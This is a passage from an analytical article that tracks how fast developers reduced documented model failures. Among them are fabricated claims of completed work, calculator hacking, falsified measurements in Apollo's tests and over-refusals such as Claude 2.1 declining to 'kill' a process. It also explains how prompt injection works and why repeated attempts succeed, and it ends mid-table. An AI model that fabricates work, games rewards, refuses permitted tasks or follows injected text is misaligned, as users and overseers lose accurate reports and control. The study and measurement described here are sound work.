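- **Coding with an obstacle.** The model lacks network or hardware access, for example, or the task is far too large.
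- **Broken tools.** OpenAI disables a tool such as the web browser or makes it return error codes.
- **Missing information.** The user asks about an image or another input that OpenAI has removed.

A little arithmetic shows why this changes what a model learns. Let *q* be the chance that a task is impossible, judging by what the model can see, and *p* the chance that it would solve the task if it were possible. Suppose that a correct solution earns 1 point, that admitting failure earns 1 point if the task really is impossible, and that everything else earns 0. Then:

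- an attempt earns (1 − *q*) × *p* on average
- an admission earns *q* on average
- admitting failure pays better when *q* is greater than *p* / (1 + *p*)

If the model solves half of the possible tasks, it should admit failure once *q*, the chance that the task is impossible, exceeds one third. When an image is missing, *q* is close to 1, so the model should admit failure. With a stubborn bug, *q* may be much lower. If it is only 20%, another attempt earns an average reward of 0.4 and an admission earns 0.2, so the model learns to keep trying.

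The grader also has to catch false claims. If it accepts half of the false solutions to impossible tasks, the threshold in this example rises from one third to one half, and the model learns to bluff more often.

OpenAI has described its reward only in words, but Shi and colleagues used exactly this scoring rule. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 73% of unanswerable maths problems, compared with 1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, which were not in the training, compared with 1% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

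The method lowered accuracy on ordinary maths tests by up to 8 percentage points. It also helped the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, much less: that model still declined only 1% of the unanswerable problems in the main test. A model probably has to be able to recognise that a problem is impossible before it can learn to say so.

OpenAI released a product with an earlier version of the fix within a month of Transluce's study. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), dated 16 May, describes codex-1, a version of o3 specialised for programming. In early testing, the model often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as editing code that did not exist. OpenAI trained it in programming environments with missing files and similar faults, and penalised reports that did not match what it had done. The share of such tasks where it correctly reported failure rose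 from 15% to 85%.

OpenAI compared codex-1 before and after the training but gave no result for o3, and codex-1 was a coding product that did not replace o3 in ChatGPT. The comparison therefore doesn't count as a measured reduction for o3. It does suggest that OpenAI spent little of the 113 days inventing the fix. Thirty days is a short time to build a new kind of safety training and ship a model with it, so OpenAI had probably started before Transluce published.

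A well-designed instruction can also reduce fabrication without retraining. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced models to call a tool that returned nothing usable. In 14.10% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or declined with a made-up excuse, such as a nonexistent policy. When an added sentence required the model to label the retrieval as OK or FAILED before answering, the rate fell by 94%, to 0.87%. Like OpenAI's training, this sentence gives the model an accepted way to report failure.

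### The results for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI compared the two models on four tests and on a large set of conversations representative of real use. AbstentionBench is scored by recall, which is how often the model held back from answering when it should have. The table subtracts recall from 100% to give a failure rate, so lower is better in every row.

| Measurement | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Fall |
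|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images (CharXiv) | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Responses flagged as deceptive in realistic conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |
| Failure to abstain (AbstentionBench) | 56% | 47% | 16% |

Recall on AbstentionBench rose from 44% to 53%. This is the only one of the five results that does not meet the one-half threshold.

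The coding and browsing tests are the closest to the failure that Transluce described, and both rates fell by well over half. These declines support a lag of 113 days. However, none of OpenAI's tests repeats Transluce's set-up, in which a model with no code tool claims to have run code.

### Why some rates fell much more than others

The two largest reductions are on tests that closely match the training. OpenAI trained the model with disabled browsing tools and then tested it on browsing tasks with broken tools, and the missing-image test matched the training in a similar way. The model may have learned to be more honest about its limits, or it may partly have learned to recognise these particular situations.

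The coding test also resembles the training, but its obstacles are often harder to spot. A missing image is obvious immediately, but a model may have to work for some time before finding that a program cannot run on the available hardware. GPT-5 Thinking was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

AbstentionBench is much less similar to the training. It draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, ones nobody knows the answer to and ones that leave out a necessary detail. For example, one might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Usually no tool is broken and no file is missing, so the model has to work out from the wording alone that it can't give a definite answer.

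The pattern is consistent with the training having worked best on familiar situations, but it doesn't prove it. AbstentionBench may be harder, and it measures something slightly different, since a model that guesses the dog's weight is overconfident but hasn't claimed to have done anything. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to test two copies of the model that differ only in whether they had the impossible-task training. The results from Shi and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since their training on maths carried over to factual questions.

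Recall also doesn't penalize unnecessary abstentions, so a model that declined every question would score 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. OpenAI's results include only recall, so they don't show whether GPT-5 Thinking declines more often to answer questions it could have answered.

### Deception in realistic conversations

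For the realistic conversations, OpenAI used a monitor that read the models' chains of thought, as it had for o1. The rate for o3 was about six times o1-preview's 0.79%, but the o1 monitor was rudimentary and OpenAI had used artificial prompts in the earlier test, so o3 was not necessarily six times as deceptive.

The share of responses flagged for deception fell from 4.8% to 2.1%. This drop is smaller than those on the three tests built around impossible tasks, but it is more relevant to users. The figures combine several kinds of deception, some minor, so the rate of fabricated actions alone was lower for both models.

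When OpenAI sorted the flagged responses by type, GPT-5 Thinking did better than o3 in every category except one. The exception was that it more often decided not to cite sources when the system prompt required them. OpenAI notes that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite. Leaving out a citation is then much better than inventing one, as o1-preview did, but the model should still have told the user why it was missing.

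In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research reports how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, across 24 test environments. The average rate was 5.12% for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5, a fall of 52%. The result depends heavily on what counts as covert. When Apollo adopted a stricter definition for one environment, an impossible coding task, GPT-5's rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%.

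In another environment, the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. Without a strongly worded goal, o3 never reported a false value, while GPT-5 did so 3% of the time. When told that nothing but the goal mattered, o3 reported false values 1% of the time and GPT-5 21% of the time. In one run, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator and a temperature for it.

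In that task, the instruments work and the model can report what they show, but an honest report conflicts with its goal. Training a model to admit that it can't do something gives it little practice at admitting a result it was told to avoid.

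## False reports of work from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

The share of responses flagged as deceptive in realistic conversations fell from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5 Thinking. It rose to 7.7% with the next model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI has released several more reasoning models since, but it has changed its tests so often that only some of the models' results can be used to judge whether the reduction lasted.

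### The relapse in GPT-5.1

The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (11 December 2025), the card for GPT-5.2. OpenAI used monitors to examine the models' chains of thought in large samples of A/B-test traffic from before release. The monitors checked for lies about which tools the model had run or what the tools had returned, invented facts and citations, answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, reward hacking, and false claims to be working in the background.

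GPT-5.1's deception rate was 3.7 times GPT-5's and 60% higher than o3's. The rate then fell by 79% with GPT-5.2. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's rate as slightly lower than GPT-5's, so it evidently considers the figures comparable.

The monitors depend on models writing down what they are doing. In April 2026 OpenAI added to the card that GPT-5.2's chain of thought was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's. In some tests, the model wrote that it should not use a hint about how to answer, yet it became more likely to choose a wrong answer. Deception that the monitor missed could therefore explain the small gap between 2.1% and 1.6%, but it is much less likely to explain the fall from 7.7%.

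GPT-5.1 was in use by 19 November 2025, so ChatGPT users had it for at least 22 days before a better model arrived. OpenAI published GPT-5.1's 7.7% rate in the same document as the better model's 1.6%. If nobody had documented the rise before then, the public discovery and the reduction happened on the same day and the lag is zero. Counting from the discovery date makes a developer look faster when it announces a failure together with its fix, so the time since release is more useful for a relapse this short.

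### Better in ordinary use, worse without an image

The deception rate also fell from 11.8% for GPT-5.1 to 5.4% for GPT-5.2 on prompts resembling conversations in which earlier models had been deceptive. It barely changed on questions that required a broken browsing tool, going from 9.4% to 9.1%, and it rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on coding tasks that OpenAI had designed to be impossible.

The worst results were on questions about missing images, which OpenAI split by how strictly the prompt controlled the answer's format. With lenient format instructions, GPT-5.1 answered as though it could see the image 34.1% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time. With strict instructions, such as "Only output an integer", the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%, close to o3's earlier rate.

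These results are consistent with the improvement in ordinary traffic, because questions of this kind are probably rare there. If one conversation in 1,000 has a missing image and a strict output rule, raising the failure rate in those conversations from 34% to 89% would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, while all other changes lowered it by about six points.

### Following instructions or admitting failure

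According to OpenAI, strict output rules can conflict with telling the user about a problem. A model told to output only an integer cannot also say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction.

A hypothetical reward shows how training could produce this. Suppose the model earns 1 point for admitting that the image is missing and *w* points for keeping to the requested format. When the prompt is "Only output an integer", an honest sentence earns 1 point and a made-up integer earns *w*. The model learns to admit the problem if *w* is below 1, but learns to make up a number if the developer raises *w* above 1 by putting more weight on following instructions.

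The data support part of this account. Strict rules made no difference to GPT-5.1 but raised GPT-5.2's failure rate by 35 points, as expected under this account. But GPT-5.2's failure rate was also 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's under lenient rules, where the conflict should be weak or absent. The total rise between the two models under strict rules was 54.5 points, so the conflict accounts for somewhat less than two-thirds of it. OpenAI says only that strict rules "partly" drove the result.

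The explanation also doesn't account for the earlier rise in failures on missing images, from 9% for GPT-5 Thinking to 34% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 did equally badly under both kinds of rule, so obedience to the format cannot be the reason. Either OpenAI changed the questions between the two cards or much of the effect of the honesty training had already worn off by GPT-5.1.

Guessing seems to do the most harm when data is missing and the prompt says "Only output an integer", because a made-up integer goes into the spreadsheet with the real ones and is hard to notice. There is still a reasonable case for obeying the format, since the user has often built software that reads the answer automatically, and a sentence could break it. But the user would at least notice a broken program. Users can avoid the conflict by allowing a special value for missing data. Sethi and Kenzhebayev gave models a similar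 option by adding a status label to their prompts.

OpenAI explains the coding result differently. In some tasks, the request didn't match the code the model had been given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, since the model made a good-faith attempt and didn't claim success without trying. That is fair if the model told the user what it had done, but the user could still be misled if it presented the new code as a change to their own project. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the flagged cases were like this, so it's unclear how much of the eight-point rise is deception in the ordinary sense.

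### Calculator hacking

One new failure in GPT-5.1 was called calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. For example, a user might ask for a town's population, and the model might enter a trivial sum in the tool, then answer as though it had looked the figure up. The search is fabricated but the tool call is real, so a check that only confirms that the model used the browser would miss the failure.

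OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking. This suggests some part of training rewarded the model for using the browser without checking that it had searched for anything. When OpenAI began tracking the behaviour for GPT-5.4, it called the category "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests the model may also have benefited from avoiding citations, which it has to give when it reads web pages but not when it does a sum. Neither the classification nor the name identifies which reward caused the behaviour.

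OpenAI wasn't tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, later showed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an automated audit would have caught it before launch. The audit searched GPT-5.1's answers in a simulated deployment for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They treat this as encouraging but limited evidence, since it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

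Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, which covered the Thinking models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It also fits two of the categories behind the 7.7% figure, reward hacking and lying about tools. It therefore probably explains a good part of GPT-5.1's relapse. It may also explain why the overall rate fell so quickly, since one specific behaviour should be easier to remove than a general tendency to misreport work.

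Williams and colleagues still found the behaviour in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4's real traffic, or about one in 2,800. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was more common than any other misaligned behaviour in the study, including fabricated facts in GPT-5.2, which occurred in 267.7 of every 100,000 turns. GPT-5.4's rate was therefore at least 87% lower than GPT-5.1's.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the first release for which OpenAI reports finding no calculator hacking. That finding comes from a deployment simulation, not real traffic. An earlier simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 21 times that. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they say OpenAI has since fixed what they think was the main cause. Calculator hacking has probably become very rare, but a count from Sol's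 real traffic would be much better evidence that it has gone.

The lag is harder to measure because the discovery date is uncertain. The GPT-5.4 card credits earlier OpenAI research with reporting the behaviour. That research is probably a December 2025 blog post that Williams and colleagues cite.

| End point | Release date | Days from December 2025 | Releases after GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 87% lower in real traffic, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 64 to 94 | 2 |
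| None found in simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 190 to 220 | 4 |

The first row gives the time from discovery to a measured reduction. GPT-5.2 may have reduced false reports sooner. It came out on or about 11 December, so if the blog post appeared later that month, GPT-5.4 was the first release after the discovery.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

In March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI stopped reporting the tests with missing images, broken browsers and impossible coding tasks. Instead, it replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations and counted several kinds of deception separately. It also added a category for asking the user for unnecessary confirmation, another habit first noticed in GPT-5.1.

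The new method can catch failures that nobody has written a test for. An audit of about 700,000 turns of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misalignment. But with the change, OpenAI stopped publishing results on the tests where GPT-5.2 had got worse. OpenAI used the new estimates mainly to check whether behaviour had got much worse, and concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring very significant increases in deceptive behaviour.

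OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some rates were higher than GPT-5.4's and others were lower. The rate of fabricated facts appeared to rise, but OpenAI suspects that some of the apparent fabrications were false alarms. It strips identifying details from conversations before replaying them, which could make a correct answer look invented, and this may have affected the two models differently.

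When OpenAI replayed coding sessions from its own staff with both models, GPT-5.5 also more often acted as though existing work was its own. OpenAI rated nearly all the misbehaviour in these sessions as low in severity, but none of the older tests would have caught this kind of false report, because the work exists and may be perfectly good.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented the completion of work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty roughly 10% less often. Fabricated facts seemed to increase again, though OpenAI says that they remain very rare and that its grader for them is less precise than its other graders.

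A 30% fall is too small to count as a measured reduction, and the evidence for it is not very strong. OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't correct for testing several categories at once. If ten categories had no real change, about one would still be called significant.

Sol also made empty promises to continue working in the background much less often than GPT-5.5 did. In a test for these promises, each set of results contained only two to five cases. In those cases, the model often planned in its reasoning to avoid making any promise, but then made a subtle one in its answer.

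OpenAI saw something similar when it gave Sol unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 had often written in its chain of thought that it would answer as if the changes had been made. Sol more often recognised that its tools weren't working, and either treated the problem as temporary or planned to be open about it. But its final answer could still present unverified work as finished, which a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss.

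Sol sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results when used inside OpenAI, where staff often run it at its highest reasoning settings. In one case it edited a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. When someone challenged it, it found that the script assigned the expected answer and that the integral it had described never produced the result. This resembles o3's invented check of a prime number, except that Sol reported the problem when challenged.

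OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly to blame, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt includes an instruction to keep going. This fits the reward calculation from the impossible-task training, because a model that puts a high value on finishing has less reason to stop and report that it can't. OpenAI says the absolute rates of these behaviours remain low.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

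For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI brought back new versions of its targeted tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests for false reports of work. The coding test counts misleading statements in the model's final message, including false claims about completed actions, available tools, checks it has run and work continuing in the background. The search test disables the search tool, asks questions that would normally need a search, and counts how often the model fails to mention that the tool is unavailable.

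At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's failure rate was about 75% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's on the coding test and about 90% lower on the search test. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products use to prevent this kind of deception, so both models' rates should be lower in ordinary use.

Astra came out 56 days after Sol reached ChatGPT. If Astra counts as Sol's successor, OpenAI took a little longer than that to reduce the false reports described in Sol's card, because it had published a preview version of the card by 27 June, at least 68 days before Astra's release. Sol continued as a separate line, so its users did not automatically get the improvement.

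Apollo Research found an even larger difference in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 more runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. After falsifying labels, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a person or withheld a correction.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It had only three days for its work. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

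OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests again on 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, and published new results for Astra on the revised tests. It released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. A week later, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the page where it lists its latest cards, included an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra but nothing for GPT-6.2. Without test results for GPT-6.2, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra's improvement carried over to it.

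### Whether the reduction lasted

The table lists the results since o3. Each bold row marks a change of test, so percentages above and below it are not strictly comparable.

| Model | ChatGPT conversations | Missing images | Broken browsing or search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests in the GPT-5 card, August 2025** | | | | |
| o3 | 4.8% | 87% | 61% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 2.1% | 9% | 11% | 17% |
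| **Missing-image test split by output rules, December 2025** | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | 34.3% strict, 34.1% lenient | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | 88.8% strict, 54% lenient | 9.1% | 25.6% |
| **Replayed conversations replace the earlier tests, March 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | no very significant increase expected | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | mixed compared with GPT-5.4 | – | – | – |
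| **Simulation method changed, July 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | misrepresented work about 30% below GPT-5.5 | – | – | – |
| **New coding and search tests, September 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | about 90% below GPT-5.6 Sol | about 75% below GPT-5.6 Sol |
| **Some alignment tests revised, 22 September 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-6.2 | no card a week after launch | – | – | – |

The lag to the first reduction is still 113 days, or one release. A reduction counted as lasting only if the rate also stayed at or below half of o3's in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The descriptions of the browsing and coding tests in the August and December cards are similar enough for a rough comparison.

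Only the browsing result passes the test, because both later models stayed far below 30.5%, half of o3's rate, when their tools were broken. That reduction has therefore lasted, and its lag is also 113 days. Nobody could have confirmed this until GPT-5.2 came out, 126 days after GPT-5.

The coding result narrowly fails because GPT-5.2's rate of 25.6% is above 23.5%, half of o3's rate. If about two points of that 25.6% were the good-faith rebuilding that OpenAI considers benign, this reduction would count as lasting too. The missing-image result fails under either kind of output rule. It is also an open case, because OpenAI's main alignment results for the models from GPT-5.4 to Astra don't include that test.

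The data do not show how long OpenAI took to achieve a lasting reduction in deception in ordinary conversations, the measure that matters most to users. GPT-5 does not qualify because deception rose again in GPT-5.1. The earliest model that could qualify is GPT-5.2, which came 239 days and three releases after Transluce's report on o3. Confirming that its reduction lasted would take two later results on the same measure, but OpenAI has published only comparisons between successive models on changing tests. None of those comparisons suggests a return to near 7.7%, so the reduction may well have lasted.

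One existing experiment might settle part of this. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, had o3 and the four Thinking models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer, and graded the answers in 19 categories. This compares five successive releases on the same test, which none of the system cards does. However, WildChat is an imprecise guide to behavior in real traffic. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave less there, the prediction was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

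## Failures first reported before 2025

GPT-4o's flattery, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hard-coding and o3's fabricated actions all became public in 2025, and in each case a successor at least halved the failure within four months. The record on five older failures is more mixed. Microsoft and OpenAI each responded to one within weeks or months, but neither published a failure rate. Anthropic more than halved another in its next release. The other two, prompt injection and factual hallucination, remain problems four years later.

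### Bing Chat's hostile conversations

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within about a week, people were posting conversations in which it insulted them, insisted they had the date wrong and made threats. Simon Willison collected examples on his blog on 15 February. The next day, the New York Times published a long conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

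Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It began to relax the limits four days later.

Microsoft limited the length of conversations two days after Willison's post, which is about as fast as any fix in this field. But it gave no rate of hostile replies before or after the change, so neither the size of the reduction nor the time it took is known. The limit probably did work, because the worst conversations tended to be long, though it did not change the model's weights.

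The starting date is also doubtful, because a user had complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 about a rude test version of the same chatbot. Counting from that post, Microsoft took about three months to respond.

The failure recurred in February 2024, when users found a prompt that made the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, demand that they worship it. Microsoft then added more filters. Nobody outside Microsoft can still test the 2023 version, so the size of the original reduction will probably stay unknown.

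### Needless refusals in Claude 2.1

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on 21 November 2023. Within days, users were sharing an example of it refusing to explain how to "kill" a process, the ordinary programming term for stopping a running program.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released on 4 March 2024, reports wrongful refusals on XSTest, a public test that includes 250 harmless questions that look dangerous. Claude 2.1 refused 35.1% of these questions, and Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, refused 9%. Retraining reduced the refusal rate by 74%. The lag was 104 days, or one release, counting from the launch of Claude 2.1. Users had also complained about refusals by Claude 2, and counting from that model's launch in July 2023 gives a lag of 237 days, or two releases.

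A developer can reduce needless refusals by making the model refuse less of everything, including requests it should refuse. Efforts to make a model refuse more harmful requests can likewise increase needless refusals, which is why this failure keeps returning in areas where developers have become more cautious. In cybersecurity-related tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI estimated that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It expected the safeguards to hinder some legitimate users, so it let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

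OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones. A model can improve on both by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### "Laziness" in GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. Users soon complained that it left work unfinished, for example by writing part of a program and telling them to fill in the rest. On 7 December OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on X. It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the behaviour wasn't intentional. On 25 January 2024 it released a new version, which it said was meant to reduce "laziness".

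OpenAI released the new version 49 days after acknowledging the problem and 80 days after launching the original. It published no failure rates for either version. In December, Paul Gauthier, who develops the open-source coding assistant Aider, had assembled 89 tasks in which a model has to reorganise existing code and is prone to leave parts out. On these tasks, the new version seemed lazier overall than the November one, although it did better with one of the two editing formats he tried.

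Using OpenAI's announcement as the end date gives a lag of at most 80 days, but the failure was still present in Gauthier's test. One person's test of one kind of task doesn't prove that OpenAI's fix failed, though it does show that an announcement is an unreliable end date.

Few people now complain that language models are lazy. In July 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6 Sol could be too persistent in pursuing a user's goal, which is nearly the opposite problem.

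### Prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a programmer, showed that text supplied to GPT-3 could override the instructions of an application built on it. Willison named the problem "prompt injection" on 12 September, by analogy with SQL injection, an old kind of attack on databases. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database its commands and its data separately. Language models have no equivalent defence, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page all reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has to determine which parts to follow.

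The problem became much more serious once models could act on what they read, because an agent with access to someone's emails can be tricked into leaking those emails, not just into writing something silly as a text-only chatbot can.

OpenAI reduced the failure quickly on some tests. Its Connectors test puts known attacks into the material that a model receives from connected tools. Subtracting OpenAI's scores from 100% gives failure rates of 35.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, 2.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. From GPT-5.5 onwards the rate rounds to zero. The 92% fall between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 took one release, and possibly less than a month. In September 2026 OpenAI retired this test and its harder companion because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

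### How attacks succeed against a model with a perfect score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on Connectors, but other attacks on it worked. The table shows the share of these attacks that succeeded against Sol and against GPT-6 Astra, which replaced it as the flagship model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors, known attacks | 0% | test retired | – |
| GPT-Red, attacks typed by the user | about 0.05% | 0.01% | about 80% |
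| GPT-Red, attacks hidden in other material | 3.77% | 0.21% | 94% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 69% |

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to block over time, because developers study the attacks and train their models on similar ones until they eventually block them all. Real attackers have no reason to keep using attacks that fail, so they look for new ones. A single new attack that works can be enough, because they can use it on many people. A score of 100% therefore shows that the old attacks have stopped working, but it is little evidence that the model would block attacks nobody had thought of when the developer built the test.

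OpenAI tried to get around this by training a model to find weaknesses in its other models, as described in *GPT-Red* (2026). The training uses self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing, so the attacks keep changing. OpenAI added the results for GPT-5.6 to that model's system card on 3 August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the hidden attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Both are smaller and cheaper than Sol, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to trick.

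OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the 94% fall was measured on a test that resembles the training, much like the fall in o3's missing-image problem. The fall was 69% on a more independent check from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them.

The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark come from people competing for prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, analysed one such contest in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Contestants had to hijack an AI agent without its user noticing. The 464 contestants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least some attacks on each model succeeded.

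For the Astra comparison, Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from contests held in the first four months of 2026, before Sol or Astra came out. The 8.5% result is therefore also based on past attacks, though more recent and more varied ones. People who attacked Astra directly and adjusted to its answers might succeed more often.

The number of attempts matters a great deal too. Suppose that each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then:

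1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For this to equal 8.5% when *n* is 15, *p* has to be about 0.6%. At that rate, the chance over 100 attempts would be about 45%. Some scenarios are harder to attack than others, so repeating the same sort of attack would succeed less often than this formula implies. Still, a failure rate that seems negligible for one attempt can be a serious problem when an attacker can easily try again.

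### How long the reduction in prompt injection took

Astra's result on Gray Swan's benchmark meets the one-half threshold. It came 56 days after Sol reached ChatGPT and 1,452 days, almost four years, after Willison named the problem. The 56-day figure understates the delay, because prompt injection was known well before Sol. The 1,452-day figure isn't strictly a lag, because OpenAI's tests don't include GPT-3 and nobody can say how much of the improvement happened earlier. Still, four years is much closer than 56 days to how long the problem has remained serious.

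OpenAI's cheaper models also got only part of the improvement. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol with methods similar to Astra's, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. But *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of 2.87% for hidden attacks, so the failure is still unresolved in the Sol line. If OpenAI used the same version of GPT-Red both times, that rate is only 24% below GPT-5.6 Sol's and nearly 14 times Astra's.

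Results from other developers are hard to compare with OpenAI's. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 relied on a Gray Swan benchmark, an automated attack tool and 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 used the Connectors test.

Even a single model's results can vary between tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises Anthropic for playing down the fact that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. It also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both descriptions of Mythos 5 can be right, because Anthropic's own system card places the model between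 Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests, which makes it worse than one of them.

In late 2026, attackers still sometimes succeeded against every model, but their success rates had come to differ widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a public contest, held from 16 to 27 November, that covered prompt injection and other kinds of attack. Across 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

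### Factual hallucination

A factual hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented date of birth. OpenAI warned in its launch post for ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 that the model sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers.

In January 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks where it should have used only the text supplied, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This first attempt reduced the rate by 49%, just short of the one-half threshold.

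Developers have quickly halved hallucination more than once, despite its reputation for persisting. Anthropic said that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2, which had come out 133 days earlier. Part of the improvement came from Claude 2.1 answering "I don't know" more often.

Hallucination rates have also gone up. When o3 came out in April 2025, OpenAI reported that it hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, OpenAI's test of what models know about public figures. The rate was 16% for o1, its predecessor, and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. However, o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a milder version of the same pattern in 2026.

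OpenAI reversed the increase in one release. On prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, it found that GPT-5 Thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. The lag was therefore 113 days, the same as for fabricated actions. GPT-5 main, the fast chat model, had 44% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-4o, a reduction too small to meet the threshold.

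Progress was slower over the next two releases. Aigazine, a news site, reports the results from the card that OpenAI published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025:

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
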